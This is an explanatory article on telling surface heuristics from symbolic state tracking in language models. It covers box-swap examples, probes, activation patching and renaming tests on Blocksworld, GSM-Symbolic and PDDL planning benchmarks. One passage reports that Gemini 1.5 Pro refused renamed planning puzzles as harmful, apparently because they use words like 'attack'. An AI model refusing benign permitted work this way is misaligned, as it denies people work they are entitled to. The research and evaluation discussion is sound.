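# Surface heuristics and symbolic state tracking in language models on formal tasks

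## What are a surface heuristic and a tracked state?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, and the resulting systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also solve problems with exact rules, such as putting the steps of a plan in order, working out what a program prints, or following objects as they change places. A model can get such a problem right by applying the rules to each change and keeping track of what is currently true, or by relying on something in the wording that usually goes with the right answer. Both methods often give the same answer on easy problems, so it is hard to know how far to trust a model on harder ones.

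### States, actions and a rule

A formal task is a problem whose rules fully fix which answers are correct. It has a set of possible states, a set of actions, and a transition rule f that gives the next state from the current state and the next action:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the state after t actions and a(t) is the action that comes next. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), a study of chess, uses the same recursion and states its main consequence, that the starting state, the rule and the list of actions together determine the final state. The phrasing of the problem and the names of the pieces have no effect on it. The state is the set of facts that, together with the rules, determines what can happen next. State tracking means finding the current state by applying each change according to the rules.

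Suppose a coin is in box A and a key is in box B, and the task is to say what is in box A after someone swaps the contents of the two boxes. This task has two states, "coin in A, key in B" and the reverse, and one action, the swap, which turns each state into the other. Box A holds the key after one swap and the coin again after a second.

A cruder rule is to name the other object whenever the text mentions a swap. Because this rule ignores the number of swaps, it gives the right answer after one or three swaps but the wrong one after two. It would score 100 percent on a test made up entirely of one-swap problems. This is a surface heuristic, a rule that gets the answer from cues such as word choice, position or frequency, and that fails when those cues don't match the state.

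Real models have done much the same. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test that asked BERT, an early language model from Google, which of two statements fits a given argument. BERT scored close to humans. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct choice. When they altered the test so that those words no longer helped, BERT did about as well as random guessing.

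### A heuristic for which problems?

A better rule for the boxes is to count the swaps and name the other object if the number is odd, or the original one if it is even. With two boxes, this rule never fails. It can still seem like a trick, because it never involves working out where the coin is.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, shows why that would be a mistake. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the theorem to treat two histories as the same state when exactly the same continuations are possible after both. No swaps and two swaps lead to the same state, because the same further swaps leave box A with the same object in both cases. One swap leads to a different state, since box A already holds the other object. Every history therefore falls into one of two classes, even or odd, and those classes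 are the two states. "Even" is another name for "coin in A, key in B", so with two boxes the odd-or-even count is the state.

The rule can fail when there is a third box, C, with a ring in it, and each swap names the two boxes it affects. Suppose A is swapped with B, then B with C. The count is even, so the rule puts the coin in A, but A holds the key and the coin is in C. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, and an even count leaves three of them possible: one with the coin in A, one with the key in A and one with the ring in A. The count rules out half of the arrangements but doesn't narrow down what is in A.

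The odd-or-even value is still useful, because combined with the contents of any one box, it determines the contents of the other two. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that some of the models they trained on shuffled objects computed this value first and then computed the rest separately. The same value can therefore be the whole state in one task, a failing heuristic in another, and a useful part of a correct method in a third.

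A rule counts as a heuristic only relative to a range of problems, and this is true across machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the pictures by position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Test pictures with the same layout as the training pictures could not have shown whether the network was using position or shape.

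Geirhos and colleagues grant that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Formal tasks leave less to judgment, because f determines the right answer to every possible problem. People still have to choose the range of problems, including how many boxes and swaps they involve and how they are worded. A bad choice can make a rule that ignores the state score well. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of earlier moves, offers a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

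### Names that carry part of the rules

A semantic anchor is a familiar name or symbol whose everyday meaning hints at how it behaves in the task. The word "swap" in the box problem is an example, because a reader knows what it does before anyone states a rule.

Researchers often study anchors with Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they stand in a required arrangement. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, print the instructions for it in two versions, one with ordinary names and one with unrelated words in their place. This is one action in both:

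| | Ordinary names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Must be true before | The block is clear (nothing on top of it), the block is on the table, the hand is empty | Province object, planet object, harmony |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding the block | Pain object |
| Stops being true | The block is clear, the block is on the table, the hand is empty | Province object, planet object, harmony |

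Obfuscation replaces meaningful names but leaves the rules unchanged. The transition rule f is the same in both columns, so the two would be equally hard for a solver that used only f. Every model that Kharlapenko and colleagues tested solved fewer puzzles with the replaced names.

The two sets of instructions differ in one respect. The obfuscated version lists every fact that an attack makes false. The ordinary version does not state that a block in the hand is no longer on the table, or that a hand holding a block is no longer empty, because the phrase "pick up" implies both. A model that fills this gap with the everyday meaning of the phrase, as a person would, gets the right answer. But it has taken part of the rule from the action's name, and that part is lost when the name is replaced.

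### Where a model can hold a state

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, handles "attack" as "att" followed by "ack". Each token becomes a long list of numbers, a vector, and the vector passes up through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of a single layer as a sum:

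new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The attention update brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, while the feed-forward update transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The intermediate numbers it computes are its activations.

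Information can move through the model only in certain directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two sets of highways, one running up through the layers at each token position and the other running from earlier positions to later ones within a layer. No highway leads back down. A result computed in the upper layers therefore cannot reach the lower layers at a later token unless the model writes it out as a token, which joins the end of the text and enters at the bottom layer.

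A model's chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before its answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought. In tests by Kharlapenko and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote an average of about 3,600 tokens per puzzle in ordinary Blocksworld and about 16,200 with the replaced names in the table.

A model can keep track of the boxes in its activations or in the text it writes. If it has to answer immediately after reading three swaps, any record of the state must be in its activations, and all the updating must happen in a fixed number of layers. If it can write first, it can note that box A holds the key after the first swap, the coin after the second, and the key after the third. Each line requires applying f once to the line before. Anyone can read and check a written state, but researchers have to examine the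 activations to test whether the model has an internal one. The two states may differ, and a model that fails to track the state one way may succeed the other way, so a result about state tracking means little unless we know whether the model could write out its steps.

The word "state" also has a looser sense that makes the question trivial. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows that any language model fits the formal definition if the state is the text so far and the action is to append a token. Tracking the boxes is a stricter requirement. The text "swap, swap" and a text with no swaps are different strings that describe the same arrangement of boxes, and a model tracks the boxes only if it treats the two texts alike when the answer depends only on the boxes.

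### Where the dispute came from

The debate over what language models do began as a debate about meaning. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language (strings of words) cannot in principle learn what the words mean, because meaning connects words to something outside them. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus can manage small talk, but it has no useful answer when the other islander, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Their similar argument about programs bears directly on formal tasks: the meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and a model trained on source code alone never sees that function.

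In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AI needed models it could update to keep track of entities and their properties, and that OpenAI's GPT-2 was an attempt to do without them. He wrote that expecting such models to emerge from ever more training text was "like waiting for a miracle".

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models represent the changing situation that a text describes. In one of their examples, a chest contains only a key, and the text continues "You pick up the key". The chest is now empty, though the text doesn't say so, and the story can't consistently go on to have someone take an apple out of it. They trained small classifiers to recover such facts from the activations of two language models, BART and T5. In a task about beakers of coloured liquid,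 the classifiers got about 75 percent of the beakers right, and they concluded that the models do represent the situation, at least in part.

That number is weaker evidence than it first seemed. Kim and Schuster (2023) pointed out in *Entity Tracking in Language Models* that 62.7 percent of the beaker states were the same as at the start, so always guessing "no change" would be right that often. In other cases, a single instruction, such as "drain the fourth beaker," was enough to work out the answer. The classifiers were right on 86.8 percent of these easy cases and on 3.1 percent of the rest. The main evidence against surface heuristics was therefore mostly what a surface heuristic would produce, though Kim and Schuster left open whether the models or the set-up caused the failures.

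In a 2022 survey that Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51 percent of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed. Later experiments have also had mixed results. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a record of the board in its activations. When they altered that record, the predicted moves changed to match. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models' next turns were nearly perfect, but their implied street map bore little resemblance to the city.

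Results for ordinary prose had improved a good deal by August 2026. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and language models on where an object ends up after a series of moves in a short story. People were right 75 to 79 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024, were almost always right without writing out any steps, and their accuracy held up when invented words replaced the objects' names. The stories involved at most four objects and four locations.

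## What evidence would tell the two apart?

The two large models that Drożdż and Heilbron tested kept their accuracy when invented words replaced the objects' names. This counts against a heuristic based on those names, but a heuristic based on sentence order would have passed too. To distinguish a surface heuristic from state tracking, we need a test on which they would give different results. The table lists the results expected from each on six tests.

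| Test | If the model uses a surface heuristic | If the model tracks the state |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the symbols and keep the rules | Accuracy falls if the heuristic depends on names, and holds if it depends on order or counts | Accuracy holds, as long as the model can still read the rules |
| Give a familiar symbol a new rule, such as making + subtract | Answers follow the usual meaning | Answers follow the new rule |
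| Lengthen the problem | Accuracy falls once the cue stops matching the state | Accuracy holds, or declines as small errors in the updates add up |
| Use cases where a named heuristic and the state disagree | The model gives the heuristic's wrong answer | The model gives the right answer |
| Read the state with a probe | The probe does no better than the cue alone would allow | The probe finds the right state even when the cue points elsewhere |
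| Change the state by activation patching | The answer changes only if the patch alters the cue | The answer becomes the one that the rules give for the new state |

The first four tests need only the model's answers, but probes and patching also need its activations, so outside researchers can use them only on open models. Cases where the heuristic and the state disagree give the clearest results, but researchers have to specify the heuristic first. Results on longer problems are harder to interpret, because a model that tracks the state with a small chance of error at each step also does worse as the number of steps grows.

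### Why renaming can't settle it

Renaming is a popular test, but steady accuracy under renaming is not sufficient evidence of state tracking. The rule from the box problem, for example, counts swaps and puts the coin back in box A whenever the count is even. It never uses the names of the boxes or the objects, so renaming them all would not change its answers, and it would still fail on the same three-box problems.

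A solver can follow the rules and still do worse with unfamiliar names, because they take more effort to read and remember. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) that people also make mistakes when only the numbers or subjects of a problem change, for instance by copying a number wrongly. Someone who had to plan with "attack" and "province" in place of "pick up" and "clear" would probably be slower too, but that wouldn't show that they had stopped following the rules.

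A drop in performance after renaming shows that the names mattered at some stage. To find out which one, a researcher can ask the model to restate a rule, then apply a single action, then solve the whole problem. A model that can't apply one renamed action has failed before any state tracking begins.

### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from a model's activations. For the three boxes, the researcher would write thousands of swap sequences, use the transition rule to work out the arrangement after each one, and run the model on the text. At a chosen layer and token the model produces a vector h. A linear probe turns that vector into a probability for each of the six arrangements:

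p(state = k | h) = softmax(Wh + b)ₖ

The probe computes a score for each arrangement as Wh + b, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b but leaves the model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on sequences not used in training.

A high score shows that the arrangement can be worked out from h, but the probe may be computing part of it. If h only listed the swaps, a powerful enough classifier could apply the rule to them itself, which is one reason to keep probes simple. A cue can also inflate the score, as it did with the beakers, where guessing "no change" was right most of the time. Scoring the probe separately on cases where the cue and the state disagree removes that problem.

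A low probe score doesn't show that the information is missing, either. In their study of shuffled objects, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether an arrangement was odd or even. In some of their small models, the probes could not read this at any layer, even though the models gave the right arrangement, which determines the answer. The information was there in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

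Even a perfect probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. A model could compute the arrangement in a middle layer but still answer by counting swaps, so an intervention is needed to test whether it uses the arrangement.

Activation patching is the standard one. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" problem and a "corrupted" one with a different answer, then runs the corrupted problem again while overwriting some of its activations with those saved from the clean run. Li and colleagues measure the effect as a share of the full difference between the runs:

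share restored = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

D is the log-probability of the clean answer minus the log-probability of the corrupted answer. Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The patch raised D by 6 of the 8 points between the two runs, so it restored 75 percent of the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a patch can overshoot or push the model the wrong way.

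The result of activation patching can depend on the direction of copying. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls copying clean activations into a corrupted run denoising, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run noising. Denoising tests whether the copied part is enough to restore the answer, while noising tests whether the model needs it. Suppose a model keeps two records of what is in box A and can use either one. Corrupting one record changes nothing, so a researcher who tried only noising might conclude that neither matters. If the model needs both records, restoring only one changes nothing, and denoising alone would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

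The most telling patch for state tracking is one that should produce an answer neither run gives by itself. In both runs, the coin starts in A, the key in B and the ring in C. The first run swaps A with B, then B with C, so A ends up with the key. The second swaps A with C twice, which puts the coin back in A. The patch copies the model's record after the first swap of the first run into the same point of the second run. If the model updates that record by the rules, the next swap exchanges the key in A with the ring in C, and the model should answer that A holds the ring. A patch that merely carried over the first run's answer would give the key.

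Activation patching works best in the middle layers. In the earliest layers, the activations still nearly copy the words, so overwriting them amounts to editing the prompt. A useful check is to patch between two histories that lead to the same arrangement, such as no swaps and two swaps of A with B. If the copied activations encode only the arrangement, the answer should not change.

A patch can also break an answer for reasons unrelated to the state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that an intervention can push a model into activations unlike any it normally produces, where almost any computation might fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. If those patches disrupt the answer as much, the original patch provides little evidence about the state.

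### Predicting a failure in advance

Once a model has failed, it is easy to find a heuristic that would have produced the failure. Suppose a model says that A holds the coin after A swaps with B and then B swaps with C, when A actually holds the key. It may have counted the swaps, ignored them, or named the first object in the text. Each explanation fits because it was chosen after the model's answer was known.

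The swap-counting account predicts that the model will answer "coin" after any even number of swaps. To test this, a researcher could write 20 new problems with an even number of swaps in which A ends up with something other than the coin. Each problem has two wrong answers, so a model that always chose one of them at random would have about a one in a million chance of saying "coin" all 20 times. If the model does say "coin" every time, random error is a very unlikely explanation. A model that ignored the swaps would give the same answers, so the set also needs problems with an odd number of swaps, where a model that counts swaps and one that ignores them would answer differently.

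The same argument applies to a model's internals. A proposed mechanism should predict the effect of an edit that nobody has yet made. Li and colleagues predicted that certain patches would produce permutations with the wrong parity, and the patches did. Explaining errors they had already observed was a much weaker test, because they could have kept adjusting the mechanism until it fit.

### Failures that have other causes

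Some features of a test change the score whichever method the model uses. The main one that inflates the score is recognition. A model that recognises Blocksworld under its new names can translate them back and use whatever it learned about the original. The control is to write puzzles whose rules match no published puzzle, and to generate them afresh for each test. *GSM-SEM* (2026) explains that fresh questions are needed because once researchers release a fixed set of renamed questions, later models can memorise that set too.

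Odd tokenisation usually has the opposite effect. A replacement name may split into several unusual tokens where the original was a single token. Numbers have the same problem. For example, 562 is one token for Meta's Llama 3 8B and three for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. A fair test uses replacement names with as many tokens as the originals, and averages results over several sets of names in case one set is unusual.

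An answer cut off by an output limit can also look like a failure to reason. With QwQ-32B, an 8,000-token limit would leave plenty of room for the average answer on ordinary Blocksworld but cut off the average answer on the renamed version. Researchers can avoid this confusion by raising the limit until almost no answer reaches it and reporting any unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

Sometimes the model has not understood what it is being asked to do. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) changed the format of the worked examples in a maths prompt. Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped sharply, and many of its answers were empty. Counting empty and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones shows when this is happening, and testing several formats shows whether the problem or the prompt caused the drop.

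A question may also have more than one reasonable answer. Researchers usually control for this by having several people solve each question independently and keeping only the questions they agree on. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) instead generates word problems with a program that first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which, then adds quantities that the answer doesn't depend on. The added quantities still distracted the models, so ambiguity can't be the only reason irrelevant details cause errors.

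Finally, a small test can produce a gap by chance. More questions make this less likely, and an interval around each score shows how uncertain it is. But ten versions of one question provide less evidence than ten different questions, which is important in the case below.

### GSM-Symbolic as a worked case

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 questions. They tested 25 models, giving each one eight worked examples and having it write out its steps. Every version of a question needs the same reasoning, so they expected a model that reasoned properly to do equally well on all of them.

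Many models did worse on the variants. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87 percent on the 100 originals and averaged 79.1 percent on the variants, although OpenAI's GPT-4o only slipped from 95 to 94.9. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were not capable of "genuine logical reasoning" and were instead trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

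The first difficulty is that the original set is small. By the usual formula for confidence intervals, a score of 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 to 92 percent, which only just includes Gemma's result on the variants. When Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each model separately, 21 of the 25 showed no statistically significant difference (none larger than chance would often produce). Three did worse on the variants and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that extensive statistical testing added little to its main point, but they accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

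Długosz and colleagues made a better comparison in 2026. They re-tested 20 of the open models and compared each original question with its own variants, which accounts for some templates being harder than others. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change, before any correction for running 20 tests. One of the eight was Gemma 2 9B, whose drop had seemed possibly due to chance when the two scores were treated as unrelated. The new comparison makes chance a poor explanation.

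The questions also differed. One original problem has a total of 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original. Models make more arithmetic mistakes with larger numbers. The ICLR Blogposts analysis used separate addition tests to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1 percent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 percent with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

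Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers throughout the dataset. When they accounted for these, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also asked the models to write their solutions as short programs so that a computer did the arithmetic. The effect of large numbers was then no longer significant.

The remaining failures were of several kinds. Gemma 2B improved when the prompt made it list every quantity before solving, which is consistent with trouble tracking which value belongs to which object. For Gemma 2 9B and the maths model Mathstral 7B, the change appeared only with the original prompt, and Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except patterns learned in training. Their evidence supports a surface heuristic in perhaps two of the 20 models. All 20 have under 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by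 current standards. When *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded maths problems for 34 models, small ones lost 9 to 11 percent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues got a more striking result with GSM-NoOp, a version that adds a clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

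Adding such clauses lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9 to 63.1 percent and that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, from 92.7 to 77.4 percent. Small samples can't explain drops this large, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found them statistically significant for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the drops to pattern matching, in which a model subtracts a number because it appears beside a word like "smaller". But showing the stronger models eight worked solutions to the same question, without the extra clause, generally did not help them. This is hard to explain on a simple version of their account, since a model that copied patterns had eight examples of the right one to copy.

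The models may instead have taken the clause about the five small kiwis as a hint. People rarely mention such a detail for no reason, so a reader might suppose that the small ones don't count. A reader has to decide which numbers in a word problem matter before arithmetic can determine the answer.

A retest in March 2026 tried to separate these explanations. It tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each of the 100 templates. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the testers had Opus 4.6 add a new irrelevant clause to each question, which produced 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then checked these for clauses that a reasonable solver might use, and only 117 questions (12.4 percent) passed. Benjamin Sturgeon published the audited set on Hugging Face.

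On the full set, the retest found almost the same drop as in 2024, but on the 117 clear questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The difference came from the wording of the clauses. Newer training can't explain GPT-4o's recovery, because the version tested was from 2024.

The testers computed their intervals over templates because the ten questions from a template are really one problem with different numbers. A model that misunderstands one of them will probably misunderstand the others. If n is the number of questions, m the number per template and ρ the correlation between answers within a template, the test is worth roughly this many independent questions:

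n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 questions, ten per template, and a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same template, the effective sample size is about 182. At a correlation of 1 it is 100, and the margin of error around a score of 90 percent is about 6 points either way, compared with about 2 if the questions were independent. To measure how much the score varied, the testers therefore repeatedly drew 100 templates at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score using all the questions from each template drawn.

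The audit is the weak point of the retest. GPT-5.5 rejected as ambiguous a clause saying that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season, which most careful readers would ignore. A language model acting as judge may be misled by the same clauses as the models under test. If so, the drop disappears because the filter removes the questions those models would get wrong. A second model also judged the clauses and passed 36 percent of them. The two judges agreed only modestly (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either judge's selection.

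With only 117 questions, a real loss of 2 or 3 points could easily go unnoticed, but a loss of 30 could not. The large drop reported in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of pattern matching until someone tests the clauses on human readers. If people ignore clauses like the one about last season's bags and the models don't, Mirzadeh and colleagues were right about those questions.

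## What happens when meaningful names are taken away?

Blocksworld has the longest record of renaming tests. In 2022, researchers at Arizona State University created PlanBench, a collection of planning tests for language models. They have since tested new models on the same 600 Blocksworld puzzles, each with three to five blocks. A companion set, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same puzzles but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, like the "attack" and "province" version shown earlier.

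For two years, scores on the renamed set stayed near zero. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on the ordinary puzzles, at 62.6 percent. No model of that generation reached 5 percent on Mystery Blocksworld, and most solved nothing unless the prompt included a worked example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed puzzles on the grounds that answering would be harmful, perhaps because the puzzles use words like "attack".

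Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they didn't know which new word stood for which old one. They put the full translation into GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 solved 10 percent of the renamed puzzles, compared with about a third of the ordinary ones. If unfamiliar words were its only problem, the translation should have brought the two scores close together.

In September 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a week after its release. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the renamed ones. They also wrote a version with random strings, because the published names might have been in its training data, and o1-preview solved 37.3 percent of that. This version also replaced the English instructions with a formal description, so the names may not account for all of the further drop. o1-preview's average time per puzzle was 40 seconds on the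 ordinary version, 83 on the renamed one and 111 on the random-string one. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that ignores what names mean, solved every puzzle in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 puzzles so that no plan could work. o1-preview correctly called 27 percent of them impossible when they used ordinary names, and 16 percent when random strings replaced the names. With random strings, it also called 11.5 percent of the solvable puzzles impossible, a mistake it never made with ordinary names.

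### 360 planning tasks, with and without names

PlanBench puzzles are small, and o1-preview had almost no room to improve on the ordinary set. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder test, which they extended in 2026 to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains (families of tasks that share one set of rules). Besides Blocksworld, the domains include pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban), running a lift (Miconic), making sandwiches for children with allergies (Childsnack) and delivering packages (Transport). The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

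Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. A program called VAL then checked the plan step by step, and a single illegal action meant the model failed the task. In the obfuscated version, random strings replaced the names of all the actions, facts and objects.

Unlike the plain-English Blocksworld instructions shown earlier, PDDL lists every effect of every action, so the obfuscated tasks contain exactly as much information about the rules as the ordinary ones. Most of the models still lost ground without the names:

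| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

Scorpion Maidu was the best of the three conventional planners in the comparison. With random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only three tasks fewer.

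GPT-4.1 is the only language model in the table that is not a reasoning model. The reasoning models could write out intermediate states before answering, but GPT-4.1 could not, because the prompt told every model to provide only the plan. Its fall from 20 to 0 may be due to this as much as to the missing names.

Each model attempted each task only once, so the scores are noisy. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 3.9 percentage points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this drop could be due to chance. The drops for GPT-5 (14.7 points) and DeepSeek-R1 (17.8 points) are too large to be due to chance. Comparing each task with its own renamed version would give a tighter estimate, as it did for GSM-Symbolic. Some scores went up. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 41 Spanner tasks with random strings and 31 with ordinary names, so either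 the ordinary names misled it there or single attempts vary a lot.

### Did Gemini recognise the puzzles?

Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised the renamed puzzles. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid with boxes to push, even though every name was a random string. It recognised the puzzles consistently in four domains and never in the other four, so we can compare how much performance it lost in the two groups.

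| Domain | Recognised? | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| *Total* | | *104* | *97* |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |
| *Total* | | *141* | *134* |

Gemini lost seven tasks in the domains it recognised (6.7 percent of the tasks there) and seven in the domains it didn't (5.0 percent). If it had depended on recognition, it should have lost far more in the second group. A few lucky or unlucky attempts could have made the counts unequal, so I would not draw conclusions from the exact tie, but a large effect of recognition would probably have been visible.

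The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to recognition. Childsnack and Spanner, both in the unrecognised group, have plans that repeat the same pattern of actions many times, and the language models did especially well on them with either kind of name. A model that finds such a pattern can extend it without keeping close track of the state. Gemini may also have used what it knew about lifts or rovers without mentioning it in its reasoning.

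Another way to make a puzzle unfamiliar is to change its form as well as its names. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recast Blocksworld as equivalent graph problems and found that Gemini 3 Pro did worse on them, probably because it had not seen problems in that form during training. However, the model occasionally solved graph problems harder than the Blocksworld problems it could manage.

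Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of its score on the obfuscated tasks by using substantially more reasoning tokens than on the ordinary ones. It sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some tasks because the limit cut off its answers.

### Renaming a quarter of the symbols at a time

Replacing every name at once can't show whether performance falls gradually as more names are replaced. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026) replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the action and fact names in the same 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, solved 67.5, 62.5, 47.5, 37.5 and 40.0 percent of them, respectively. It attempted a plan every time, and the additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that the rules did not allow at that point.

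These figures are rough because they come from only 40 problems. The 95 percent interval runs from 52.0 to 79.9 percent with no renaming and from 26.3 to 55.4 percent with full renaming, so the two overlap slightly. Debnath and colleagues therefore rely on the difference between no renaming and full renaming, not on the steps in between. The fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

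In a separate test in the paper's appendix, the same model solved 30 percent of Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 35 percent with replaced names. The two sets contained different problems, so this is not a clean comparison, but it shows how much a score can depend on which 40 problems a model gets.

The model was also instructed to reason through the changes but return only the final list of actions, and its output could not exceed 2,048 tokens. The result therefore comes from an older model with little or no room to write out the state, and is weak evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro would respond to partial renaming.

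### How much did the names give away?

Renaming does little harm to a model's performance if the original names never helped. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Hero's Journey, in which a model reads accounts of past quests, infers a hidden rule, such as which weapon defeats which kind of guardian, and then has to carry out a new quest in the right order. In one version the characters, traits, items and places have ordinary names such as "ranger", and in the other they have nonsense names such as "krev_A".

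The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model succeeds in fewer attempts. GPT-5.4-mini's scores with ordinary and nonsense names differed by 0.001. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.126 higher with nonsense names on tasks about choosing an item, but showed no clear difference on tasks about the order of steps. Zheng and colleagues had made the rules unrelated to the real world, so that a large enemy might need a small weapon. The ordinary names therefore gave no useful hints and could mislead a model that looked for them.

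Names revealed far more in the puzzles used in *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which come from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle shows words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver must work out enough of the grammar to translate new ones. These are not quite formal tasks, because the solver must discover the rules before applying them, but a model that already knows the language can skip that step.

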